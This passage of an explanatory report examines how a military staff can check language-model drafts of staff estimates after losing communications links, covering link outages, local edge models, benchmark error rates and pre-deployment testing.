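# Checking language-model estimates when a military unit loses its communications

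## What checking does a field unit lose when its links fail?

A staff estimate is a military staff's written judgement of a situation and its options, prepared to help a commander decide. It covers the enemy, the ground, the unit's own forces and the time available, and it normally leads to a recommendation. Staffs have begun to draft estimates with language models, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A headquarters in the field checks these drafts largely over radio and satellite links, because the databases, the intelligence reporting and most of the specialists are elsewhere. Jamming, distance, battle damage or a fault at a satellite company can cut those links. A local model, which runs entirely on hardware the unit carries, keeps producing drafts in the same confident tone after the links fail, but the evidence that could show a draft to be wrong becomes slow to reach,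 then rare, then unavailable.

### What an estimate contains, and how a model gets it wrong

US Army doctrine defines a running estimate as "the continuous assessment of the current situation", which a staff uses to tell whether the operation is going as the commander intended and whether the next ones are supportable. *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) quotes this definition. Four Army trainers and analysts wrote the paper, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned first issued. It takes its list of an estimate's contents from an Army field manual: facts and assumptions, the state of friendly forces, enemy activities, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with the associated risk.

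The paper criticizes headquarters for filling the estimate with raw data and leaving the conclusions to the end. It argues that the conclusions should come first, and uses a sum to explain why. If 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, the commander needs the 9, and the staff should keep the 2, 4 and 3 to hand so that others can verify the work.

A sum like that can be wrong because someone added incorrectly or because an input was wrong, for example if the four should have been a seven. Verification means comparing a claim with evidence that does not come from the model that made it. Redoing the addition by hand qualifies, but it tests only the arithmetic. Checking the four requires a record, a sensor or a person who knows the correct figure.

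A language model's answers need to be checked against outside evidence because of how the model writes. During training, it processes a very large body of text and adjusts itself to predict the next word or piece of a word. It then writes by repeating that prediction, adding each new word to the text it predicts from. Later rounds of training shape the tone and usefulness of the answers, but the model still writes one likely word at a time. The likely sentence is very often true, which is why these models answer so many questions correctly. But the model also produces likely-looking sentences when the training text was thin or the answer depends on something that happened this morning. A wrong grid reference has the same form as a right one, and the model looks nothing up unless somebody connects it to a source of records.

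This fluent invention is known as hallucination. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has argued against the use of its tools in battle partly because models may hallucinate the missing pieces when data is wrong or absent. This is a journalist's summary of a company's position in a dispute with the Pentagon, so it is weak evidence of how often local models err. But the mechanism is well known, and a unit that has lost its links will normally be missing data.

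Asking the same model a second time adds little independent evidence, because the second answer depends on the same training and inputs. An error in either can affect both answers.

### One draft, four claims

Suppose a battalion is holding a river crossing. The battalion, the enemy and all the numbers are fictional. At 0630 its intelligence officer has a local model draft the enemy part of the estimate, and the draft contains four claims:

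1. The enemy tank battalion opposite has 31 tanks: three companies of ten, and one tank for its commander.
2. At 0600 that battalion was in a wood 40 kilometres by road from the crossing.
3. At a road speed of 20 kilometres an hour, it could reach the crossing two hours after setting off.
4. It will wait for dark and then try to seize the crossing intact.

All four statements would look alike, but they are of different kinds. The 31 tanks are a doctrinal fact, the number that type of unit has on paper, which changes over years. A reader can easily mistake this for the number running today. The wood is a dated fact, which may have been true at 0600 and false a few hours later.

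The two-hour estimate comes from dividing 40 kilometres by 20 kilometres per hour, so it is only as accurate as those two numbers. The speed is what planners call a planning factor, a stored multiplier for estimating what an operation will involve. If the tanks are actually 20 kilometres away, they are one hour away, and the two-hour estimate is wrong even though the division was done correctly.

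The last claim is a judgement. At 0630 it is neither true nor false, because the enemy commander may not have decided. An officer can ask only whether the reasons for it are good and whether somebody with more information would reach the same view. The advice in Small Wars Journal, written for human staffs who could produce their workings on demand, would put this claim at the top of the page. When a model drafts the estimate, that layout puts the claim that is hardest to check where the commander looks first.

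### The evidence sits somewhere else

Getting that evidence over a link is called reach-back. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines it as obtaining products, services, forces or equipment "from organizations that are not forward deployed". The department's *Outside the Continental United States (OCONUS) Cloud Strategy* (2021) describes American troops abroad as reliant on reach-back to the United States for data repositories, analytical tools and artificial intelligence. It calls getting and sharing information over bad links the most significant challenge those troops face.

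At battalion level, reach-back often means a request for information, which is a question one headquarters sends to another. In *The Field Artillery Battalion S2 and the Integrating Processes*, Captain Preston Quinn advises intelligence officers to know their information gaps and to ask early and often. He lists three possible sources of answers: the higher echelon, national resources, and experienced staff in the same command post. A unit needs a working link to reach the first two.

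To check the claim about 31 tanks, the battalion needs a database of how enemy units are organised, which a higher headquarters or a national agency maintains. A short query is enough because the answer does not change from day to day.

Checking the claim about the wood requires an intelligence feed, a continuing supply of information such as drone video, satellite imagery, intercepted signals and sightings from neighbouring units. A database entry about the enemy's position only records what was known at some earlier moment. The feed also helps check the two-hour estimate because it supplies the distance, and higher headquarters may know of a blown bridge on the route that would change the speed.

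To check the judgement about nightfall, the battalion needs analysts. An analyst at division may have seen bridging equipment moving up forty kilometres to the north, or may have read enough about this enemy commander to doubt that he attacks at night. Some headquarters also keep a red team, a group that argues the situation from the enemy's side. These people provide a second opinion based on different information.

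Analysts who could give a second opinion are scarce. *Fighting for Intelligence in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Appelhans, Liesmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five of the Army's eleven active divisions have an intelligence and electronic warfare battalion. The other six have only a company with little analytic capability, and most manoeuvre brigades cannot process the data their own small drones and sensors now collect. Even the 101st Airborne Division, which has such a battalion, had "too few analysts" for the drone reporting in an exercise called Operation Lethal Eagle 25.1. The paper argues for a redesign that would add analysts, which is a reason to emphasise the shortage, but the exercise finding comes from an after-action review. A battalion with perfect links may therefore still wait a long time for a second opinion. When the links fail, it loses that imperfect check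 and has few people of its own to reproduce it.

In Ukraine, according to Appelhans and colleagues, units often combine reconnaissance and targeting close to the front, and commanders act without validation from above. They can do this partly because they have their own drones and a shared digital map called Delta, but these also need communications links.

### How links fail, and for how long

The military uses the abbreviation DDIL for denied, disrupted, intermittent or limited communications. The second D stands for "disconnected" in the Pentagon's cloud strategy and "degraded" in the Army War College article, but in each case the term covers everything from slow links to none. The tactical edge consists of the forward units and vehicles that work with little computing power and unreliable links. The Department of Defense says that users there have little bandwidth, face limits on the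 size, weight and power of their equipment, and must avoid detection.

That last condition means a unit may cut its own link, because radio signals give away positions. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Russia had found and struck Ukrainian command posts by following the traffic sent up to them, and that the lesson shaped the radios in the US Army's new command system. Checking a claim by radio therefore carries a risk of being found that checking it in an office does not. A battalion that doubts a draft may have a working satellite terminal and still have a sound reason to keep it off.

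The best-documented failures come from Ukraine, and several of them were not caused by jamming. Ukrainian forces depend heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, partly because it has resisted jamming well. On the night of 24 July 2025, an internal software failure took the service down worldwide. Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications* quoted Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's drone forces, announcing at 10:41 p.m. that Starlink was down "across the entire front". By his account in Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink back online overnight* (2025), service returned between about 12:35 and 1:05 a.m., and the whole incident lasted 150 minutes.

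The accounts differ on how much the outage mattered. Brovdi wrote that combat missions continued without video. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company OCHI combines the feeds of thousands of drone crews, told Reuters that without the internet the ability to fight "is practically gone". Brovdi was describing what his crews did that night, while Dmitriev was describing a general dependence on the internet, so Brovdi's report is better evidence of what happens over a single night. For checking, the more useful detail is that the crews kept flying but lost live video.

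Starlink failed again, more briefly, on 15 September 2025. According to Komersant Ukrainian's *Starlink fails again at the frontline* (2025), outages began at around 07:00 Kyiv time and connections started to come back at 08:02.

Russian troops, who had also been using Starlink, had a longer outage. They lost access in February 2026, while most Ukrainian users, who had managed to register their terminals, kept it. OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, wrote that Russian forces relied mainly on traditional means of communication for several days, which according to some sources limited their activity. By 9 February a Ukrainian radio specialist was reporting mass deliveries of replacement terminals that work through Russian satellites.

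Ukrainian forces had a milder version of the same experience in October 2026, after the White House ordered limits on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. A soldier in an artillery unit told Reuters (*Starlink disruptions felt on the front lines of Ukraine*) that internet speeds at his position had fallen and contact with headquarters had deteriorated, though neither was lost. He said the slower connection had made it harder to detect and intercept incoming missiles and drones. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps told NV on 14 October that it had cancelled some drone missions (*Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h*, 2026).

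The documented cuts lasted about an hour, two and a half hours and several days, and the slow spell was still going on when journalists described it. All of these cases involved one commercial network, and units had other radios. They are good evidence of how long a link can stay down, but nobody was testing a language model's drafts during any of them, so they don't show how staffs check a draft in the meantime.

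Exercises should fill that gap, but so far they do so only partly. In one recent US Army test, officers cut a company of rocket launchers off from the rest of its formation and ordered it to carry out a fire mission with the data it had. The launchers shared data among themselves and completed the mission, according to an executive of Anduril, which leads the contractor team, who spoke to The Washington Times. This is a contractor's account of its own product, and it shows that data kept moving among the launchers, not that the data was correct. The Army then planned a larger exercise in Colorado for May 2026, called Ivy Mass, with electronic warfare and cyberattacks. The Marine Corps says that it tests its own systems with communications "degraded or denied", but Defense One found it hard to learn whether any of those tests cut the connection to the cloud, the remote data centres on which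 large models run.

### Which checks go first

A link usually degrades before it fails, so a unit loses some checks before others. The order depends on how much data each check needs, how quickly its answer goes out of date, and how many times the two ends have to exchange messages. This is an inference from what each check requires, and nobody has published a measurement of it for staff estimates.

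A slow link, such as a poor radio channel, might carry 10,000 bits a second. At that speed, a two-kilobyte text message, enough for a question about enemy organisation or a short reply, takes under two seconds to send. A two-megabyte photograph takes nearly 27 minutes. Live video needs perhaps two million bits a second, 200 times the link's capacity, so it cannot get through.

The battalion therefore loses the feed first, or at least the richest part of it. It can still look up the 31 tanks, ask division by text whether anyone has seen the enemy battalion, and put its view about nightfall to an analyst, although the exchange is terse and competes with orders, fire missions and calls for medical evacuation. But it cannot see the wood as it is now. If it asks for a photograph, the image will be half an hour old, and the tanks could have driven nine kilometres in that time.

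**Brief windows.** At the next stage, the link comes and goes, or the unit switches it on for a few minutes at a time. In AFCEA's *U.S. Military Confronting Challenge of Keeping Soldiers Informed in DDIL Areas*, Alan Delgado, a networks chief at US Army Pacific, said he wants units to connect by whatever means they have, update quickly without clogging their data streams, and move on to the next decision.

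For the 31 tanks, an intermittent link is nearly as good as a permanent one, because the fact being checked changes over years and a six-hour delay does no harm. The staff save up their queries, send them in one window and collect the answers in the next.

The same delay also makes the report of tanks in the wood out of date. The tanks could have travelled as far as their speed multiplied by the age of the report. At 20 kilometres an hour, they could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of the wood after one hour. After two hours the radius is 40 kilometres and includes the crossing, so the tanks could already be there. The September 2025 outage, which lasted about an hour, would have left the battalion with a poor but usable picture of where the tanks were. The 150-minute outage in July would have lasted long enough to make that picture unusable. After several days without news, as in the Russian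 case, the report would have been no help in locating the tanks.

The calculation becomes less reliable as the position goes out of date, which is easy to miss because the arithmetic is still correct. Anyone who divides forty by twenty again will still get two and may be reassured.

When the links work only in windows, the judgement suffers in a different way. A good second opinion is a conversation. The analyst asks what the battalion's scouts heard in the night, the answer changes the analyst's mind, and the battalion learns from the change. Each turn now has to wait for a window. The battalion can send its draft in one window and receive a written comment in the next, but the comment rests on whatever division understood from the first message, and the situation may have changed by the time the comment arrives.

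Without any link, the battalion also loses the look-up, unless somebody saved a copy beforehand, but the local model is not affected. Andreas Hellander, whose company Scaleout sells software for running AI on disconnected equipment, told TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that a cut-off node goes on working with its last approved model. He also said that a cut-off platform loses outside context, and that targeting on a partial or stale picture is risky. His firm profits from the first point, so the second is more telling. A Small Wars Journal article advises units without a network to be ready to share their running estimates by analogue means, and a claim copied onto a paper map looks as certain as it did on the screen.

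| Claim in the draft | Check while connected | Stage at which the battalion loses the check |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy battalion has 31 tanks (doctrinal fact) | Query to a database of enemy organisation | No link |
| At 0600 it was in a wood 40 km away (dated fact) | Live video, imagery and sightings from other units | Slow link for video and most imagery; brief windows for text reports, once the gaps approach two hours |
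| It could reach the crossing in two hours (calculation) | Current position from the feed; state of roads and bridges from higher headquarters | Brief windows, with the position; the arithmetic itself needs no link |
| It will wait for dark, then attack (judgement) | Discussion with analysts at higher headquarters | Brief windows for a discussion; no link for a single written reply |

The table assumes that only the link has failed, but the people at the far end may also be unavailable. In July 2025 the 101st Airborne Division ran an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in which the cells that process and distribute intelligence were degraded or simulated as destroyed. Appelhans and colleagues write that this severely disrupted the continuity of intelligence, delayed critical decisions and reduced understanding of the situation. A battalion below such a division could have a fast,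 clear link and nobody to answer it. The order in which it loses checks would then change. It would first lose the check on the judgement about nightfall, while it could still retrieve the figure of 31 tanks from a remote database in a second.

Checking does not fully recover as soon as the link returns. While the battalion was cut off, its sightings were not reaching division, so division's position for the enemy tanks may be older than the one on the battalion's map. The Department of Defense wants disconnected users and their data to merge back into the wider system seamlessly, and the Marine Corps is still working out a related problem. Captain Mason Millsap, who works on AI for Marine forces in the Pacific, said at the AFCEA conference that one open question was how a tactical unit's local model should interact with the larger tools that senior headquarters use. When the battalion's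 draft and division's picture differ about the wood, somebody has to compare the times of the reports before deciding which version to correct.

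## How reliable is a model that runs on the unit's own hardware?

When a battalion loses its links, it usually loses access to its best language model, its databases and its analysts, because the largest models run only in data centres. It keeps whatever model fits on a laptop or a small server in the command post. A good local model may do nearly as well as a cloud model on questions about written doctrine, but it stores far fewer facts, and the smallest local models do badly at weighing a tactical situation. Published tests give only a rough idea of the gap. To find its own model's error rate, a unit has to test the model on about a hundred questions before deploying.

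### What units can already get

Most of what is public about these products comes from their makers. EdgeRunner AI sells language models that run on a soldier's own computer. In July 2025 it opened its software to Department of Defense users at no cost, according to Military Embedded Systems' *AI assistant for warfighters is now in beta for military users* (2025). The model behind it had 24 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training and the usual measure of a model's size. In November 2026 the company's chief executive told Blaze News (*This futuristic tech company is militarizing the PC*, 2026) that HP would sell computers to the military and federal agencies with an EdgeRunner model already installed, so a staff may soon have a local model on its machines without having asked for one.

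The company's newest Army model is EdgeRunner-Camo, which it announced in August 2026 and built with the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. In *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate*, EdgeRunner AI claims that the model cuts error rates by up to 37% on six new Army benchmarks. That figure is the best result, not the average, and the announcement does not name the model used for comparison. A staff officer deciding how far to trust a draft needs to know the comparison model's error rate, because a 37% cut would leave about 25 wrong answers in 100 if that model got 40 wrong, but about 6 if it got 10 wrong.

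The training data came partly from CamoGPT, a chatbot that the Army center runs. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer there, told the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* that an Army-specific model would be much better at recognising Army acronyms and giving advice based on doctrine. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), relaying The Defense Post, adds that the team worked from 1.4 million CamoGPT conversations and removed questions that needed outside tools or extra retrieval. The outlet wrongly describes CamoGPT as an EdgeRunner product, so its details deserve some caution. If the team did remove those questions, it left out the kind that a cut-off staff most wants to ask, such as where the enemy battalion is now. A buyer would have to test whether the finished model declines to answer such questions for lack of information or answers them anyway.

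Legion Intelligence sells Centurion III, a laptop-sized computer for units whose communications are denied, disrupted, intermittent or limited. The company showed it in May 2026. With a connection, it uses cloud models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without one, it runs open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. The supported open-weight models include Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (2026).

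These products already have uses close to estimate work. ExecutiveBiz (2026) lists intelligence summaries and mission planning among Centurion III's functions, and Legion says Centurion supported the intelligence staff of XVIII Airborne Corps in an exercise with contested communications. Both descriptions come from the company, and neither article gives an error rate.

### A change of model that the reader may not notice

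Centurion III switches from cloud to local models "without operator intervention", according to Military Embedded Systems, so staff in a command post under attack don't have to reconfigure software. But the local models are weaker, and neither article mentions an on-screen notice when the switch happens.

Suppose an intelligence officer spends a week with working links checking GPT-5.5's answers against division's database and finds 5 wrong in 100. Then the link drops, and gpt-oss-20b, running on the unit's own hardware, drafts the next estimate in the same window. Suppose it gets 20 in 100 wrong. Both rates are invented. A draft with twenty factual claims would then contain about four errors, but the officer, relying on the rate measured for GPT-5.5, would expect one.

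The communications failure that forces the unit to use the weaker model also cuts off the database, which would have let the officer soon notice that more answers were failing. The officer therefore keeps an opinion of the model that is no longer accurate. An intermittent link makes the problem worse because one estimate may contain paragraphs from both models. A reader who knows the subject and finds the first paragraph sound may trust the second, even though a different model wrote it.

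Putting the model's name and the time above each paragraph would remove most of this confusion. Legion says its audit logging continues offline. If the log records which model wrote each paragraph, a staff could check it afterwards, though probably not before the commander decides.

### Why a smaller model makes more mistakes

Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI projects for the Army, said that storage and computing power barely limit AI at the strategic level. "Down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story," he told Heininger (2025) in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

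A model that runs on the unit's own hardware has to be smaller. Language models store facts in their parameters, so a smaller model has less room for them and is least reliable on facts that are rarely mentioned. *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese-language benchmark, compared models of different sizes within the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and the larger versions made fewer errors in all three question formats. Models in the same family share much of their design and training, so size is the main difference between them.

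The second consequence is quantization, which means storing the parameters at lower precision so that the model fits. At 16 bits each, 20 billion parameters take up 40 gigabytes. At 4 bits they take up 10 gigabytes, which fits in the graphics memory of a strong laptop. But 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so quantization rounds each parameter to the nearest of 16 levels. Quantization methods reduce the rounding error by rescaling the levels for small groups of parameters, but some precision is still lost.

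How much compression reduces a model's reliability depends on the method. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b with most of its parameters already in a 4-bit format, so a unit that runs it at 4 bits is using it as OpenAI intended. A unit that compresses a model published at 16 bits to fit a laptop may be running a version that the developer never tested.

The local model's training data also ends on a particular date. If the enemy has since increased its standard tank battalion from 31 tanks to 40, the model will still report 31, with no sign that the figure is out of date. The model is also somewhat less reliable on events shortly before the cut-off, because people have written less about them than about older events. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) gives an average error rate of 79.6% on prompts about 2020 and 82.3% on prompts about 2022, but this is only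 weak evidence because the difference is small compared with the spread between prompts.

Developers can train a model on more recent material, but it will still have a cutoff date. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter defence model trained on American doctrine and on questions drawn from ten years of defence news, because doctrine alone does not cover new deployments and exercises. That news also began to go out of date when training ended.

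Web search can mask this weakness, but only while the model is connected. Documents stored on the unit's own machine can partly replace search, but they also go out of date.

### Error rates on plain facts

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports how OpenAI's open-weight models performed without web browsing, which a cut-off unit would also lack. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% correctly and 91.4% incorrectly. The larger gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly. OpenAI's o4-mini, a cloud model from the same year, answered 23.4% correctly and 75.0% incorrectly.

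SimpleQA does not resemble a staff's questions, because OpenAI built it from obscure facts that strong models get wrong. A question about the standard strength of a well-documented tank battalion is much easier, so the 91.4% cannot serve as an estimate for the claim about 31 tanks. The ranking of the models applies better to a staff's questions than the rates do. OpenAI attributes the ranking to size, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world and tend to hallucinate more. The gap to the best cloud models is probably wider than the gap in these figures, because o4-mini was itself a small model. Those cloud models can also search, which OpenAI says tends to reduce hallucinations.

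On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer only about 2% of the time. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, it got 15.5% right and 53.2% wrong, so it declined nearly a third of the time. Because the rate can vary this much with the kind of question, a staff that sees the model decline a question about a general's career shouldn't assume that it will also decline a question about a bridge it knows nothing about.

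*A Geometric Analysis* covers other small models, mostly released in 2023 and 2024. Error rates ranged from 66.4% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 to 87.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. For each model, the analysis kept only prompts that the model answered correctly at least some of the time, which excluded up to 41.5% of them, so the rates don't describe ordinary questions. But they show that one correct answer from a small model is poor evidence that its next answer to the same question will be correct.

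*From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), by Stanford's Hazy Research group, is more optimistic. It puts open local models only 6 to 12 months behind the leading cloud models on most personal-AI tasks. The group was releasing software for local AI at the time and so had an interest in the conclusion, but the estimate is plausible, because much of what people ask a personal assistant to do involves material they supply, such as messages to summarise. A staff that asks the model to summarise twelve reports is doing something similar, but asking for an enemy battalion's standard strength relies on the model's memory, which is where a small model is weakest.

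### The company test of EdgeRunner 20B

The most favourable published evidence for a local military model comes from its maker, EdgeRunner AI. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained gpt-oss-20b further on 1.6 million question-and-answer records it had generated from military documents and websites. The company then compared the resulting model with GPT-5, one of the strongest cloud models at the time, on four sets of questions with answers from official doctrine.

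The company produced the questions for three of the sets with AI assistance, and three Army officers with more than 45 years of combined experience checked them. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth set by hand. Another language model, Atla's Selene, marked the free-text answers against the reference answers.

The table gives results for both models at their medium reasoning setting, which controls how much a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. A positive number means EdgeRunner 20B made more errors than GPT-5.

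| Test set | Questions | EdgeRunner 20B's errors relative to GPT-5's | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | −26.7% | 14.5 | No |
| Combat medic | 446 | +32.0% | 22.0 | No |
| Cyber | 142 | +39.3% | 56.3 | No |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | −5.4% | 1.8 | Yes, EdgeRunner better |

Across all three reasoning settings, the company made twelve comparisons. EdgeRunner 20B won three, GPT-5 won two, and seven showed no significant difference. FitzGerald and colleagues describe the seven as matching GPT-5, which is too generous because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models are equally good. On the cyber set, for example, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, and the test was too small to tell whether that was chance. Only the general knowledge set was large enough to measure a small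 difference, and there the two models were close.

Even that result doesn't include the model's actual error rate, which a commander would want to know. The company published only relative errors, and 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 could mean 9.5 wrong answers in 100 or 38. It keeps the questions secret for national security reasons but offers American service members and civil servants an audit on request.

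The test questions may also give the company's model an advantage over GPT-5. The company produced the three checked sets by adapting the generator it used for training data. It removed the overlapping questions it found, but the remaining ones may still resemble the training questions in style and source, and GPT-5 was not trained on those.

With those reservations, the test is decent evidence that a 20-billion-parameter model can learn doctrine well. The scores came from a version the company had already compressed back to the 4-bit format. But the questions resemble the claim about 31 tanks, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the same model can judge what an enemy commander will do at nightfall.

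The extra training may have made the model worse at arithmetic. At the low reasoning setting, EdgeRunner 20B made significantly more mistakes than gpt-oss-20b on grade-school arithmetic. One such result in eighteen comparisons on general tests could be due to chance, and the difference disappeared at the medium setting. But estimates involve a lot of arithmetic, and a staff in a hurry might choose the low setting.

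The temptation is greater on weak hardware, where answers take longer. Answers on the military sets averaged 2,625 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the reasoning. At the speeds the company measured for gpt-oss-20b, an answer of that length takes ten seconds on a powerful desktop graphics card and nearly two minutes on a light laptop.

### WARBENCH: what happens to tactical judgement

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly in *WARBENCH*. They turned 136 episodes from conflicts since 1945 into anonymous scenarios and asked nine models for a course of action in each. Three were closed cloud models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three were large open models also reached over the internet, and three (Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) ran on a gaming laptop with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory.

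Each answer earned up to ten points: three for choosing the right targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting the unit's own troops. The decision quality score is this total divided by ten, so it ranges from 0 to 1. A second score, compliance, is the share of legally sensitive choices in which the model's recommendation followed the law of war.

With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84 for decision quality, and the three small models averaged between 0.17 and 0.22. All nine models did better in wars between states, which are the closer match to a battalion defending a river crossing against a tank battalion, than in civil wars and insurgencies. Even in wars between states, the best small model scored 0.36, against 0.93 for Claude.

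Li and colleagues then reduced the small models from 16 bits to 8 and to 4.

| Model | Decision quality at 16 / 8 / 4 bits | Compliance at 16 / 8 / 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 / 0.18 / 0.12 | 35.0% / 23.5% / 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 / 0.18 / 0.15 | 38.5% / 27.0% / 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 / 0.15 / 0.10 | 31.0% / 19.0% / 7.5% |

Compliance appears to fall steadily, by about 12 percentage points at each compression step, although the paper describes a collapse at 4 bits. The total loss is still large, as the three models kept between a quarter and two fifths of their 16-bit compliance scores at 4 bits. Decision quality held up better, but it was so low to begin with that it had little room to fall. A staff that tried only a few tactical questions after compressing its model could miss most of the damage.

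Turning on the reasoning mode of the small model, Qwen3.5-4B, did not help much. Its decision quality rose from 0.19 to 0.20 and its compliance from 38.5% to 42.4%.

The tests of missing and contradictory information matter most for a unit that has lost its communications. Li and colleagues first deleted 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences in each scenario. Claude's score fell from 0.84 to 0.82 with 20% missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. In a separate test, they replaced facts in the scenario with conflicting reports from sources that looked credible. With 40% of the information contradictory, Claude scored 0.48, lower than with 60% missing, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

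The answers did not become more cautious as the information got worse. When Li and colleagues removed the sentences about terrain and civilians but left the troop numbers, the models often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, the models tended to follow one and ignore the others. In both cases the staff would receive a recommendation that looked complete, with no sign of what was missing.

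A battalion that has had no feed for six hours has a gap in its information. It has a contradiction when the 0600 report still places the enemy tanks in the wood but its own scouts hear engines much closer. In one experiment on anonymized history, contradictions did more damage than gaps, so a staff should probably remove a report it knows is out of date before asking for a new draft, or at least mark it as old. Nobody has tested this inference on a live estimate.

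WARBENCH used three language models as judges (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2), which were also among the models tested. If a judge gives higher scores to answers written like its own, the gap between the large and small models will look wider than it is. Comparisons within one model, such as Claude's fall from 0.84 to 0.48, are less affected because the same judges scored both conditions.

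Li and colleagues compared the three judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, and each judge agreed with the experts on 23 to 25 of them. That check covered yes-or-no decisions about legal violations, so it provides little evidence about the ten-point tactical score. The experts who designed the scoring were specialists in military law.

The small models also poorly represent the models units are now getting. They have roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-20b and EdgeRunner 20B have 20 billion. The same 16-gigabyte laptop could have held a 20-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. Li and colleagues tested nothing between the 4-billion class and models far too large for a laptop. The weakest of those large models scored between 0.5 and 0.85, depending on the scenario. A 20-billion-parameter model would probably score somewhere between the two groups, which is a very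 wide range.

### Measuring the model before deployment

No published figure gives the error rate of the battalion's model, running on its own laptop, on the kinds of questions its staff ask. The staff can measure this by known-answer testing, which means asking the model questions they can already answer and counting the errors. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* similarly calls for moving AI evaluation from fixed benchmarks towards realistic tests in the field of use.

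Suppose the intelligence section writes 100 questions about enemy organisation, equipment and planning factors, with answers from current records. It disconnects the laptop, puts the questions to the local model and has a person mark the replies. The model gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 20%. Another 100 questions of the same kind might have produced 16 errors or 25, so the section needs to know how far 20% could be from the model's true error rate on such questions.

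The standard error measures that uncertainty. It is the square root of p × (1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the error rate and n is the number of questions. Here it is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100, which is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the true rate lies within roughly two standard errors of the measured one. The section can therefore estimate that its model gets between 12% and 28% of such questions wrong.

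That range is wide but usable. The commander can expect two to six errors in a draft with twenty claims of this kind, so an unchecked draft almost certainly contains some. With only 25 questions and 5 errors, the range would run from about 4% to 36%, which is too wide to act on. With 400 questions and 80 errors, it would narrow to between 16% and 24%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many questions, so each added question helps less. Getting within 5 points either way would take about 250 questions.

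If the model answers 30 questions without an error, its true error rate could still be nearly 10%. A dozen correct answers in a quick trial are even weaker evidence that it is reliable.

The overall error rate can also hide large differences between subjects. Suppose 50 of the 100 questions concern American doctrine and the model misses 3, while the other 50 concern enemy organisation and it misses 17. The error rates are 6% and 34%, so staff who relied on the 20% average would trust the model too little on doctrine and far too much on enemy organisation. It would be better to test a hundred questions for each kind of claim that matters than a hundred in total.

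Writing good test questions is difficult. Park and colleagues had a model generate 8,163 questions from doctrine and defence news, then used GPT-5 to remove any that were unclear, poorly supported or impossible to answer without more context, which left 2,638 open questions. They also produced 973 multiple-choice questions. These are quicker to mark but overstate the model's ability, since with four options it will get about a quarter right by guessing. The staff should prefer open questions with short answers and avoid copying them from published collections, because the model may have been trained on those.

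Some questions should cover things that changed after the model's training ended, such as a reorganisation last spring, to show whether the model declines to answer or gives the old answer. It helps to count right, wrong and declined answers separately, as OpenAI's figures allow. If two models give the same number of right answers, one that often declines is safer than one that never does, because it gives fewer wrong answers.

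The model's judgements can be tested too, although less precisely. After an exercise, the staff know what the opposing force planned. They can give the model the reports that were available at 0600 on the day, ask what the enemy will do, and compare the answer with the plan. They can then delete two fifths of the sentences and repeat the test to see how the model behaves when reports stop arriving. Few units have a hundred finished exercises, so this will show the kinds of mistake the model makes but will not give a reliable error rate.

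The result applies only to the exact model that the staff tested, at the precision and reasoning setting they used, so they need to test again after an update. A unit with a Centurion III should also pull the network cable during the test to see which model answers. The system supports at least three local models, so the staff need either a score for each one that might take over or a setting that fixes which one does.

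## What can still be checked without a link?

By testing a model before deployment, a staff can estimate how many of its claims will be wrong, but not which ones. To find a particular error, a cut-off battalion needs evidence from outside the model. It still has its own scouts and drones, neighbouring units within radio range, the people in the command post, and any documents loaded onto its machines before the link failed.

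In the river-crossing example, the staff can use these sources to look up the 31 tanks in a minute or two and redo the division in seconds. They can't see a wood 40 kilometres away, but they can find out whether the tanks have come close. They can test the claim that the enemy will wait for dark only part by part.

### Scouts, drones and the unit's own vehicles

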